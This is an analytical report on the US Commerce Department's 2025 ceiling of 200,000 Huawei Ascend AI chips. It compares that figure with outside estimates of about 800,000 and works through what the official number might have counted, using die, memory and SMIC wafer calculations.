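# The US Commerce Department's estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025

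## What the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, gave a House subcommittee the Commerce Department's estimate that "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity" in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000". He said the department also projected that "most or all of that" would go to companies within China. Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025) quotes his full sentence. Ascend is the Chinese technology company Huawei's line of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, and a Chinese alternative to those of the American company Nvidia.

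Most outside analysts, both before and after the hearing, put Huawei's 2025 output or shipments at 700,000 to 800,000 accelerators. Kessler did not explain how his department had reached its much lower number, and neither he nor the department appears to have published a method since. The main evidence of what the number meant is therefore the wording of the testimony and the exchanges that led up to it.

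Kessler is Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security and heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. President Trump nominated him in early 2025 (Kessler 2025, *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler*), and he still held the post in July 2026. He described the bureau's mission as safeguarding "the crown jewels of the American economy", meaning critical technology and supply chains (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

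The June hearing was about the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), Trump wanted $303 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026, while other agencies faced steep cuts, and part of the money would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's notice, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), lists Kessler as the only witness before the Subcommittee on South and Central Asia. The subcommittee's chairman, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, opened by calling the bureau's mission critical to winning "the AI arms race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing*, 2025).

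### From wafer to accelerator

People in the industry use "chip" for several different objects, and a count varies a good deal depending on which object is counted. A factory prints many copies of one circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield.

The Ascend 910B and 910C, Huawei's main accelerators of 2024 and 2025, need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as working logic dies. HBM is stacked in layers and placed beside the dies so that data reaches them fast enough. A packaging plant joins the dies and memory on a common base to make an accelerator, then tests it. The plant loses some units too, so packaging has its own yield.

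The 910B has one large logic die and the 910C has two. The machine that prints circuits can expose only a limited area at a time, which caps the size of a die, and a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. A designer without access to finer manufacturing can still get a stronger accelerator by putting two dies into one package, but every 910C needs two working dies. As an invented example, suppose a factory prints 1,000 dies and 400 of them work. Those 400 could go into 400 units of the 910B or 200 of the 910C, and if one package in ten then fails, Huawei has 360 or 180 left. If it made only 910Cs, "chips" could accurately refer to the 1,000 printed dies, the 400 working dies or the 180 finished units.

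Production capacity and shipments also differ. Capacity is how much a company could make in a period, and the scarcest input limits it. Logic dies, for example, are of little use without HBM. Shipments are what the company delivered, and they can exceed a year's new production if the company uses parts it stocked earlier.

Huawei designs its logic dies but has relied on contract manufacturers to make them, including Taiwan's TSMC, the world leader in contract chipmaking. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* recounts that the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List during the first Trump administration. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American technology to a company on that list. In 2020 the department extended the restrictions to foreign factories that use American tools, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei turned to SMIC,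 China's leading contract chipmaker.

SMIC is also restricted, mainly in the machines it can buy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, American and allied equipment controls have kept SMIC at "7nm", a generation of manufacturing that TSMC brought into volume production in 2018. Since December 2024, US rules have also covered sales of HBM to China. Despite the controls, Huawei obtained Ascend logic dies from TSMC through intermediaries. Analysts estimate that it got two to three million, which SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calls a "die bank". An accelerator that Huawei finished in 2025 could therefore contain logic dies from either SMIC or TSMC.

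### Lutnick's answer to Senator Coons

Congress had heard the 200,000 figure eight days before Kessler spoke. On 4 June his superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, appeared before the Senate Appropriations subcommittee that covers the department's budget (Lutnick 2025, *Opening Statement*). The number came up casually during questions from Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat (Rev, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*), rather than in Lutnick's prepared text.

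Coons first asked how American manufacturing of advanced AI chips compared with China's. Lutnick said that the United States was making "200,000 wafers" against a demand of 10 million, and that a deal with TSMC would raise this to "1.2 million chips", which he then corrected to wafers. Coons asked how many advanced chips China would make that year. "They say they're making them and they are not," Lutnick replied, crediting American restrictions on tools. Coons said that the *Financial Times* had reported fewer than 400,000 and that the true number might be lower. Lutnick replied, "Yeah, I think probably closer to 200,000."

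The estimate first became public when Commerce Secretary Lutnick, speaking to Senator Coons, adjusted a newspaper figure that Coons had just quoted. Lutnick qualified his answer with "I think" and "probably", and he did not name Huawei or Ascend in the exchange. Coons had introduced the subject as "AI chips" and then asked about "advanced chips". Coons summed up the answer as 200,000 "of the most advanced chips" made in China, and Lutnick did not object.

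Less than a minute earlier, Lutnick had used the same number for American wafers. One wafer holds dozens of logic dies the size of an AI accelerator's, so 200,000 wafers and 200,000 chips are very different quantities. He may have confused them, but the transcript gives no particular reason to think so. Coons had given the Chinese figure in chips, and Lutnick answered with half that number.

Press accounts made the category even less clear. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says China Is Far Behind* (Zuhair) quotes a Bloomberg passage describing the 200,000 as advanced chips of the kind that train AI services "or run smartphones". The market-research firm TrendForce (2025) repeated the description the next day. Lutnick and Coons did not mention smartphones in their exchange, and 200,000 would be far too low if it included smartphone chips, because Huawei sells millions of phones with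 its own advanced processors. The phrase reads like a journalist's explanation of what an advanced chip is, so it is poor evidence of what the Commerce Department had counted.

### Huizenga's question and Kessler's reply

Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Huizenga raised Lutnick's recent remark early in the hearing of 12 June. Huizenga asked Kessler whether 200,000 was the US government's formal figure, and whether it referred to Huawei's advanced AI chips or to all Chinese AI chips.

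Kessler's reply, the sentence about Ascend capacity, answered the second question clearly enough. His number covered Huawei's Ascend line, not phone processors or accelerators from other Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Lutnick had given the same number when asked about China as a whole. Most likely he had the Huawei estimate in mind and used it for the whole country, though neither man said so.

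Kessler answered the first question less completely and cited no document. "Our assessment" implies more than a guess, and Zafar took it to mean that the government as a whole had made an assessment. But "our" could refer to BIS, the Commerce Department, or the department together with the intelligence agencies.

Kessler said it was critical "not to have a false sense of security" about the number, because China "is investing huge amounts to increase its AI chip production" and to improve the product. Reuters also reported from the hearing that 200,000 was below Huawei's own demand. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, called it "a surprisingly small number" and asked how, in that case, China was closing the gap. Kessler responded by describing US policy. He said the United States was promoting American AI chips around the world, through deals such as those Trump had just concluded in the Middle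 East, while export controls kept American technology from helping companies like Huawei advance.

Later, when discussing allies whose controls did not match American ones, Kessler was franker about the system's limits. Zafar quotes him as saying that the system had encouraged adversaries to look for "alternative pathways to acquire advanced technology" and that they were "very good at finding ways around the rules". Kessler did not connect this with the estimate of 200,000 chips, although the TSMC dies are a leading example of such a pathway.

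The low estimate and the warning not to trust it both suited a bureau that was asking for a larger budget. The estimate suggested that controls were working, and the warning suggested that they would need more enforcement to keep working. This does not make the estimate wrong, but the setting gave Kessler little reason to dwell on how uncertain it might be.

The House has issued the official record as U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025), Serial No. 119-24. There is also a video recording, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) cited in a letter to the department that July. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

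### What the sentence commits to, and what it leaves out

Kessler's statement was a forecast. He spoke in June, with more than six months of the year left, and said capacity "will be" at or below 200,000 chips. Because the figure was an upper limit, an actual capacity of 120,000 would also have been consistent with it. The testimony does not indicate what the department thought the actual capacity would be.

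The first half of Kessler's estimate was about capacity, but in the second half he projected that "most or all of that" would "be delivered", which refers to actual chips. Either he assumed that Huawei would produce at full capacity and ship all its output, or he was using "capacity" loosely to mean output. The distinction matters because Huawei had a large stock of dies from earlier years, which it could use in chips delivered in 2025.

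Accounts of the estimate soon dropped these qualifications. That same afternoon, Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei could make "just 200,000", which turns a ceiling into an estimate. In a letter of 18 July, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) attributed an estimate of "about 200,000 advanced chips" to Kessler. Later in the year, the forecast for one year had become a standing annual rate when Coons, in remarks that Capitol Releases reproduces, recalled Lutnick testifying that China "can currently only produce 200,000 advanced AI chips per year".

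The most consequential change came in a second letter to Lutnick, dated 25 August, from the select committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar. "As you noted" in the Senate, Moolenaar wrote, the department projected that Huawei could "indigenously manufacture only up to 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He kept the upper limit but credited Lutnick with what is recognisably Kessler's statement about Ascend. He also added the word "indigenously", which neither official used in the statements quoted from the two hearings. Moolenaar may have known from other contacts with the department that the estimate covered only Chinese-made parts, or he may equally have supplied the word himself, as a natural gloss in a letter about what China could make on its own.

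Kessler did not explain how the department made its estimate, including whether it worked from SMIC's wafers and yields, worked from the supply of HBM, or relied on intelligence about Huawei's plans. He also gave no error range or level of confidence. Moolenaar's August letter proposed basing future export rules on a yearly intelligence assessment of Chinese capability made with at least medium confidence. The public record does not show whether the 200,000 estimate would have met that standard.

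Kessler also did not define "chip". Huawei and the industry ordinarily use "Ascend chip" to mean a finished accelerator, so that is the more natural reading, but an official working from factory data might well mean a logic die. Each 910C contains two logic dies, so if Huawei made only 910Cs, 200,000 dies would yield at most 100,000 accelerators, and fewer after packaging losses. Kessler did not name the 910B or the 910C, or say in what proportion he expected Huawei to make them. The Ascend line also includes smaller processors that are not comparable to Nvidia's accelerators.

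Kessler also did not say whether the estimate included chips with dies made abroad. The phrase "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity" could include accelerators that Huawei assembles in China around dies from TSMC, but it could just as well cover only what SMIC could make. In December 2025, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that the available evidence pointed to Huawei's flagship having been made "in Taiwan and South Korea" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025).

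## How outside analysts estimated Huawei's 2025 output

The most detailed outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output start from two stockpiles: logic dies from TSMC, and HBM, mostly from Samsung. Each stockpile limits how many accelerators Huawei could have finished, regardless of how much SMIC could make.

### The TSMC dies and the Korean memory

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was one of the intermediaries that obtained TSMC dies for Huawei. It had TSMC make a logic die that matched one inside the Ascend 910B. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million dies of that design and that they probably ended up with Huawei.

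Government officials gave a lower figure to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They said TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B logic dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to CSIS's March 2025 report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Each 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for 1 million 910Cs. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave 750,000.

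That figure is the total number of 910Cs Huawei could ever build from 2 million TSMC dies if it used none of them in 910Bs. It is not an estimate of 2025 output. Huawei had already shipped hundreds of thousands of 910Bs in 2024.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put the stock at more than 2.9 million dies. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an April article for the firm, wrote that Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo. They calculated that 2.9 million dies would make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025. This figure is also an upper limit, because it assumes that no dies are lost in packaging.

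In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, had found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C. It also found an older generation of HBM and parts from the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling the chips. A few samples cannot show what share of all 910Cs contained TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues had claimed in April that the share was very high, because every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained them.

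Huawei stockpiled memory in much the same way. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The US government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in between. The plan had leaked to Bloomberg in August, which gave buyers even more warning. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. CSIS gave a more cautious estimate, citing industry sources who said Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of its expected production.

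### SemiAnalysis' count and the memory limit

The fullest public estimate came from SemiAnalysis on 8 September 2025, three months after Kessler testified. It put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. The 2025 total included 653,000 910Cs, leaving 152,000 910Bs. Both totals include accelerators with TSMC dies as well as those with SMIC dies.

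Converting these accelerators to dies shows how much the TSMC stock mattered. The 2025 mix needs 1,458,000 working dies. SemiAnalysis' estimate for 2024 was 450,000 910Bs and around 50,000 910Cs, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI chip sales. Those chips need about 550,000 more dies, bringing the two-year total to roughly 2 million. If a quarter of all 910Cs failed in packaging, as CSIS' sources said, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million dies.

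A stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies could therefore have covered everything Huawei shipped in both years. With only 2 million, Huawei would have needed about half a million working dies from SMIC. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months and wrote that Huawei's output would have been "much lower" without them.

SemiAnalysis thought memory, not logic dies, would limit Huawei to 805,000 accelerators in 2025. It expected SMIC alone to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. Elsewhere in the same article, it calculated that Huawei would make 1,175,000 accelerators in 2025 if it had enough memory to use all of its die capacity. These two estimates are hard to reconcile, but both are far above 805,000.

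It said this was because Huawei had no good replacement for Korean HBM. CXMT, China's main memory maker, had not shipped much of it, and US controls had closed the direct route. According to Patel and colleagues, one way companies got around the controls was to attach Samsung memory to a cheap logic die and ship the package to China as a permitted finished chip. They used weak solder so that buyers could remove the memory. By September SemiAnalysis believed that this trade had stopped. It also noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to loosen the HBM controls, but not to expand access to TSMC or chip-printing machines.

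The memory argument is stronger for 2026 than for 2025. A 910C needs eight stacks and a 910B needs four, so SemiAnalysis' 2025 total requires about 5.8 million stacks, less than half of the 13 million. Some of the rest went to other Chinese companies, into accelerators Huawei built in 2024, or into packages that failed. Epoch AI tried to account for this by assuming that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, that 80 percent of packages worked, and that Huawei finished roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2025. On those assumptions, Huawei entered 2026 with enough memory in stock for another 280,000 910Cs.

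If Epoch is roughly right, Huawei had not run out of memory in 2025. It may have been rationing its supply, or something else may also have been slowing production. Bloomberg's sources said that the difficulty of joining two dies during packaging partly explained a persistent shortage of Huawei's best accelerator (*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Bloomberg report in Gulf News, 2025).

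### The other estimates

Newspapers, banks and market researchers also published totals, mostly with little or no explanation of how they were calculated. The lowest came from the *Financial Times*, which, according to TechPowerUp, reported in February 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. Even this total of 400,000 chips is twice Kessler's maximum. The report was probably the source of the figure that Senator Coons put to Lutnick in June. The newspaper's figure for 2024 was also low, at 200,000 910Bs, while most others reported 400,000 to 450,000, according to Epoch AI.

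In April, the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources expected Huawei to deliver more than 800,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips during the year. TrendForce reported that the customers included state-owned telecom carriers and TikTok's parent company.

The next estimate came from the Japanese bank Mizuho. While making a case for Nvidia's shares, its analyst Vijay Rakesh put the Ascend 910A, 910B and 910C "potentially at 700k+ units in 2025E", as quoted by Wccftech. The "E" stands for "estimated". TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) omits the "potentially" and describes the units as expected shipments. Mizuho's total includes the 910A, an older model that most of the other estimates leave out.

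Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C, according to Epoch.

On 30 September, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei to Double Output of AI Chip as Nvidia Wavers in China* (2025) reported that Huawei intended to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. The longer text in Gulf News supports this figure. It reported that Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and had set aside about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects.

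Two more figures came out after the year ended. The market-research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped around 812,000 "AI chips" in 2025, according to a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Epoch compared other analysts' numbers and settled on about 800,000.

| Date | Source | What it counts | Number for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
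| February 2025 | *Financial Times*, in TechPowerUp | Planned production of 910Bs and 910Cs | About 400,000 |
| April 2025 | *Wall Street Journal*, in TrendForce | Expected deliveries of 910Bs and 910Cs | Over 800,000 |
| May 2025 | Mizuho, in Wccftech | 910A, 910B and 910C units | Over 700,000 |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Shipments, mainly 910Bs and 910Cs | 805,000 |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | Production of 910Cs only | About 300,000 |
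| No date given | Bernstein, in Epoch AI | 910Bs and 910Cs | 700,000 |
| April 2026 | IDC, in Khaleej Times | Shipments of accelerator cards in China | About 812,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 910Bs and 910Cs | About 800,000 |

### The same estimates in dies and computing power

All of these estimates fall between 700,000 and about 812,000 accelerators, except the plan reported by the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg's figure for a single model. The estimates would agree less if they counted dies, because analysts disagreed about how many of the accelerators were 910Cs, which have two dies each.

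Epoch also compares accelerators by computing power, using Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, as the unit. It divides each Ascend model's rated arithmetic speed by the H100's. Published ratings for the Ascend models vary, so Epoch runs a simulation that draws from a range of speeds and a range of unit counts. For 2025 Epoch AI gets 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000. The 910C supplies about 460,000 of them and the 910B about 70,000, so a 910C counts for a little over three-quarters of an H100 and a 910B for about a third. Applying the same ratios to the other estimates that give a split between models produces these approximate figures:

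| Estimate | 910Bs | 910Cs | Logic dies needed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | 300,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 180,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 1,050,000 | 390,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1,400,000 | 530,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 1,458,000 | 550,000 |

SemiAnalysis' total is 15 percent higher than Bernstein's for accelerators, but about 40 percent higher for both dies and computing power. The die column counts only dies in finished accelerators. If packaging losses matched CSIS' figure, SemiAnalysis' 2025 mix would have used about 1.9 million dies.

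Bloomberg's report also gave a figure of up to 1 million dies for the whole Ascend line in 2025, which counts dies in inventory and allows for Huawei's own yield estimates. About 600,000 would go into 300,000 910Cs. If the rest went into 910Bs, Huawei would finish at most 700,000 accelerators, the same total as Bernstein's and with a similar mix. SemiAnalysis' mix needs almost 50% more dies than Bloomberg's maximum, too large a gap for rounding to explain.

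H100-equivalents also compare chips by their specifications rather than their performance in use. CSIS cites reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found the 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running finished models and was unattractive for training new ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to perform worse in practice than its measure implies, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

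### How independent the estimates are

Some of the eight estimates depend on others. Epoch, for example, did not count Huawei's accelerators itself. For the 910C, it chose a figure close to SemiAnalysis', explaining that SemiAnalysis gave far more detail and knew the industry better, while the other estimates were "simply reported in the media". That choice is reasonable, but it means Epoch's 800,000 adds little support to SemiAnalysis' 805,000. Epoch's memory model also starts from the same 13 million stacks.

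Notebookcheck was also less careful with SemiAnalysis' numbers. Its account of the teardown said Huawei was on course for 653,000 910Cs with two TSMC dies each. That total matches SemiAnalysis' figure, which included dies from SMIC. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, thanked Heim for comments on a draft, so even the estimates of the TSMC stock are not fully independent.

The *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg each relied on unnamed sources, and Bloomberg's appear to have known Huawei's internal projections. Their reports are probably independent of SemiAnalysis' model. But the *Journal*'s figure was a forecast made in April, and it could easily have been too high or too low. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei had struggled to get 910Cs out for much of the year before output improved over the summer. Mizuho and Bernstein may have had good sources, but the published accounts of their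 estimates do not show how the firms reached them.

IDC's count is the best check on the total because IDC made it after the year ended and covered the whole Chinese market. It put total shipments in that market at about 4 million accelerator cards, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese companies. Its figure for Huawei is within 1 percent of SemiAnalysis' forecast, which was made with almost four months of the year left. The match would be weaker evidence, however, if IDC included smaller Ascend processors for running trained models, which SemiAnalysis' 910B and 910C figures leave out.

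Reuters' account does not make clear whether IDC counted small chips as well as the main data-centre accelerators. It describes the market as one for "AI accelerator" servers and cards, which should exclude chips inside cameras or other devices but could include small cards that plug into servers. IDC's figure for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, allows a rough check. IDC credited Cambricon with around 116,000 cards. Cambricon's annual report gives sales of 117,436 units across all its products, and Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of these were its main data-centre accelerator and the rest small chips for other devices. IDC's figure is closer to the total for all products, which is slight evidence that it included small chips. But the total and the estimate for the main accelerator differ by only about 6 percent, well within the expected error of a market estimate.

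It is therefore safest to treat the 812,000 as an upper limit on the number of 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei shipped within China. Reuters didn't break IDC's count down by model, so it can't be used to tell whether Huawei's 910C shipments were closer to Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 or SemiAnalysis' 653,000.

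## What the 200,000 may have counted

Kessler's phrase "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity" could describe several counts. The table lists six, with the closest outside number for each.

| What the 200,000 could mean | Closest outside number for 2025 |
|---|---|
| All advanced Chinese chips, including phone processors | Tens of millions of Huawei phones a year (Epoch AI) |
| All finished Ascend accelerators | About 800,000 |
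| Ascend logic dies | Up to 1 million (Gulf News) or 1.46 million (SemiAnalysis' mix) |
| 910Cs only | About 300,000 (Gulf News) or 653,000 (SemiAnalysis) |
| Accelerators with SMIC logic dies | No published count |
| Accelerators with only Chinese parts | No published count |

The 200,000 figure cannot have included phone processors, because Huawei sells far too many phones. The Kirin 9020, one of its recent phone processors, measures 137 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, so about 460 fit on a wafer. If 70 percent of them work, SMIC could produce 200,000 in about ten hours at the capacity SemiAnalysis estimates for the end of 2025.

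### All Ascend accelerators, dies or 910Cs

Kessler's words most naturally refer to every finished Ascend accelerator, wherever its parts came from. In that case, the department's ceiling was about a quarter of what Huawei shipped in 2025. It also implied a fall of at least 60 percent from SemiAnalysis's estimate of 507,000 accelerators shipped in 2024. Kessler told the same hearing that China was catching up quickly and investing heavily to increase production, which would be odd if he expected such a large fall. But the department may have had a much lower figure for 2024, as the *Financial Times* did.

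Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, seems to have read the estimate this way, since he described 800,000 910Cs as four times the US government's number. SemiAnalysis' published figure for 2025 was 805,000, but McGuire wrote that it expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 accelerators that year, which would back up the official estimate. The SemiAnalysis article gives 250,000 to 300,000 as the number of 910Cs that Chinese memory could support in 2026.

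If the department was counting logic dies, the gap is wider, because 200,000 dies make at most 100,000 910Cs. Bloomberg's sources, in a report published by Gulf News, expected up to five times as many dies in 2025, and SemiAnalysis' mix of accelerators needs seven times as many. Kessler also projected that most or all of the 200,000 would go to companies in China. Huawei's customers buy accelerators and servers, not dies, so this projection fits finished products better.

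If the official estimate counted only 910Cs, it is closer to Bloomberg's figure of 300,000. Huawei offered 200,000 of those to customers, which matches Kessler's ceiling exactly, and US officials could have learned of the sales plan. But the units Huawei kept would still have used production capacity, so Kessler should have included them. SemiAnalysis' figure of 653,000 is also more than three times his ceiling.

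Lutnick's exchange with Coons is further evidence that the 200,000 was not a count of 910Cs alone. He was responding to the *Financial Times*' total of about 400,000, of which only 100,000 were 910Cs. He seemed to be lowering the newspaper's estimate, but if he meant only 910Cs, he was doubling its figure for that model.

### Chinese logic dies or entirely Chinese accelerators

Epoch AI suggested a different explanation in the notes to its chip sales data, writing that the official number "may be scoped to chips produced entirely in China's indigenous supply chain". That would exclude every chip with a foreign part, and so most of the chips other analysts counted.

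Taken literally, Epoch's explanation requires far more Chinese memory than seems to have existed. At eight stacks each, 200,000 910Cs need 1.6 million stacks, or 2 million if a fifth of the packages fail. If Huawei made only 910Bs, it would need half as many. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026.

Epoch AI later found that CXMT was making too little HBM at the start of 2026 for hundreds of thousands of Ascend accelerators. This is probably why Huawei's first new accelerator of that year, the 950PR, uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. For all of 2026, Epoch expected Chinese HBM to support only about 240,000 accelerators, all of a newer model that needs four stacks instead of eight.

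If China could make almost no accelerators entirely from its own parts, 200,000 would be a strange ceiling to choose, although Kessler's wording, "at or below 200,000", would still be correct. The department could also have overestimated CXMT, but nothing in the testimony suggests that it had looked at Chinese memory.

This objection disappears if the department required only the logic dies to be Chinese. Huawei could then have paired SMIC dies with Korean memory, and 1.6 million stacks are only about an eighth of the 13 million that SemiAnalysis thinks China obtained. The word "capacity" also fits this reading, because chipmakers usually measure capacity by the number of wafers a factory can process, and the dies TSMC had already made needed no further factory capacity in 2025.

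On this reading, the official number and the outside totals could both be right. If TSMC supplied only 2 million dies, Huawei needed about half a million from SMIC across 2024 and 2025. If a quarter of those were lost in packaging, the rest would make just under 200,000 910Cs. If TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies instead, Huawei might not have needed any from SMIC. Either way, Huawei could have shipped 800,000 accelerators in 2025 with fewer than 200,000 of them using SMIC dies, as long as most of those chips were 910Cs.

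### How many wafers SMIC would need

A calculation of SMIC's output starts with the size of the die. The 910C's two logic dies measure about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so simple division gives 106 dies. Rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle, so the usual correction for the wafer's edge reduces this to about 80. Mizuho estimated the 910C's yield at around 30 percent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). At that yield, 24 of the 80 dies would work.

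SMIC would therefore need about 8,300 wafers to make dies for 200,000 910Bs, or 16,700 wafers for the same number of 910Cs. That is roughly 700 to 1,400 wafers a month over a year. SemiAnalysis gave 45,000 wafers a month as a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below by the end of 2025. The 200,000 accelerators would use about 1.5 to 3 percent of that capacity.

Lower yields and packaging losses raise the share, but not by enough to make 200,000 accelerators difficult for SMIC:

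| 200,000 accelerators of this model | Die yield | Share lost in packaging | Working dies needed | Wafers a month | Share of 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 30% | None | 200,000 | 700 | 1.5% |
| 910C | 30% | None | 400,000 | 1,400 | 3% |
| 910C | 40% | 25% | 533,000 | 1,400 | 3% |
| 910C | 30% | 25% | 533,000 | 1,850 | 4% |
| 910C | 20% | 25% | 533,000 | 2,800 | 6% |

The yields of 20 and 40 percent come from the *Financial Times*. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the newspaper reported in February 2025 that Huawei had doubled its yield from 20 percent to nearly 40 percent within a year. The packaging loss is the one CSIS's industry sources described. The capacity of 45,000 wafers a month is a year-end figure, so SMIC's capacity was probably lower for much of 2025. If it averaged 30,000, to take an invented number, the last case in the table would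 use about 9 percent of it.

SMIC could have made enough dies for many more than 200,000 accelerators. At a 30 percent yield, 45,000 wafers a month would produce about 13 million Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. If the department was counting SMIC dies, it must have assumed that SMIC would use only a small part of its capacity for Ascend.

SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC was doing that because its yields on large dies were poor, so the smaller phone processors made better business sense. Epoch AI uses a simple model to show why die size matters. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without one is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. If 70 percent of Kirin 9020 phone processors work, D is about 0.26, and only 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre Ascend dies would work. One wafer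 would then produce about 320 good phone processors or 14 good Ascend dies.

Huawei's new chip design fits this account. Its 2026 accelerators, the 950 series, have two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch thinks yield was the likely reason for the smaller dies. In the same model, a wafer would provide about 50 good dies of that size. The new accelerators also have less processing power than the 910C. McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, took this as a possible sign that SMIC had made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs. The redesign suggests that SMIC found the older, larger die hard to make in quantity, but it doesn't prove McGuire's claim.

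### SemiAnalysis' objection and the possible replies

SemiAnalysis rejected the official estimate in September 2025, calling the reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips "significantly off the mark". It argued that SMIC could easily increase production, and that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity would be enough to make more than a million Ascend dies, as soon as early 2026. The wafer calculation supports this. At 24 good dies per wafer, a million dies a year would take about 3,500 wafers a month, or 8 percent of 45,000.

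SemiAnalysis' estimate for 2025 itself is more doubtful. Its forecast of SMIC's output that year comes to about 2.5 million dies. At a 30 percent yield, that would take 8,700 wafers a month, or 19 percent of SMIC's year-end capacity. That is rather a lot for a product that, according to the same article, got a "relatively low percentage" of SMIC's capacity. SemiAnalysis also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, when it should have written millions a year. That many wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of this size, including the bad ones.

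Even so, SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could supply dies for about 1.5 million accelerators in 2025, more than seven times the official ceiling. So if the ceiling covers only chips made with SMIC dies, it is consistent with estimates of Huawei's shipments but not with SemiAnalysis' estimate of what SMIC could supply.

Officials could correctly say that phones used some of SMIC's capacity, but phone processors can't have filled its production lines by themselves. At 320 good processors per wafer, even 50 million phones would need only about 13,000 wafers a month, less than a third of the year-end capacity. SMIC also makes accelerators for Cambricon, but SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make its network switches and server processors, which left more of SMIC's capacity free.

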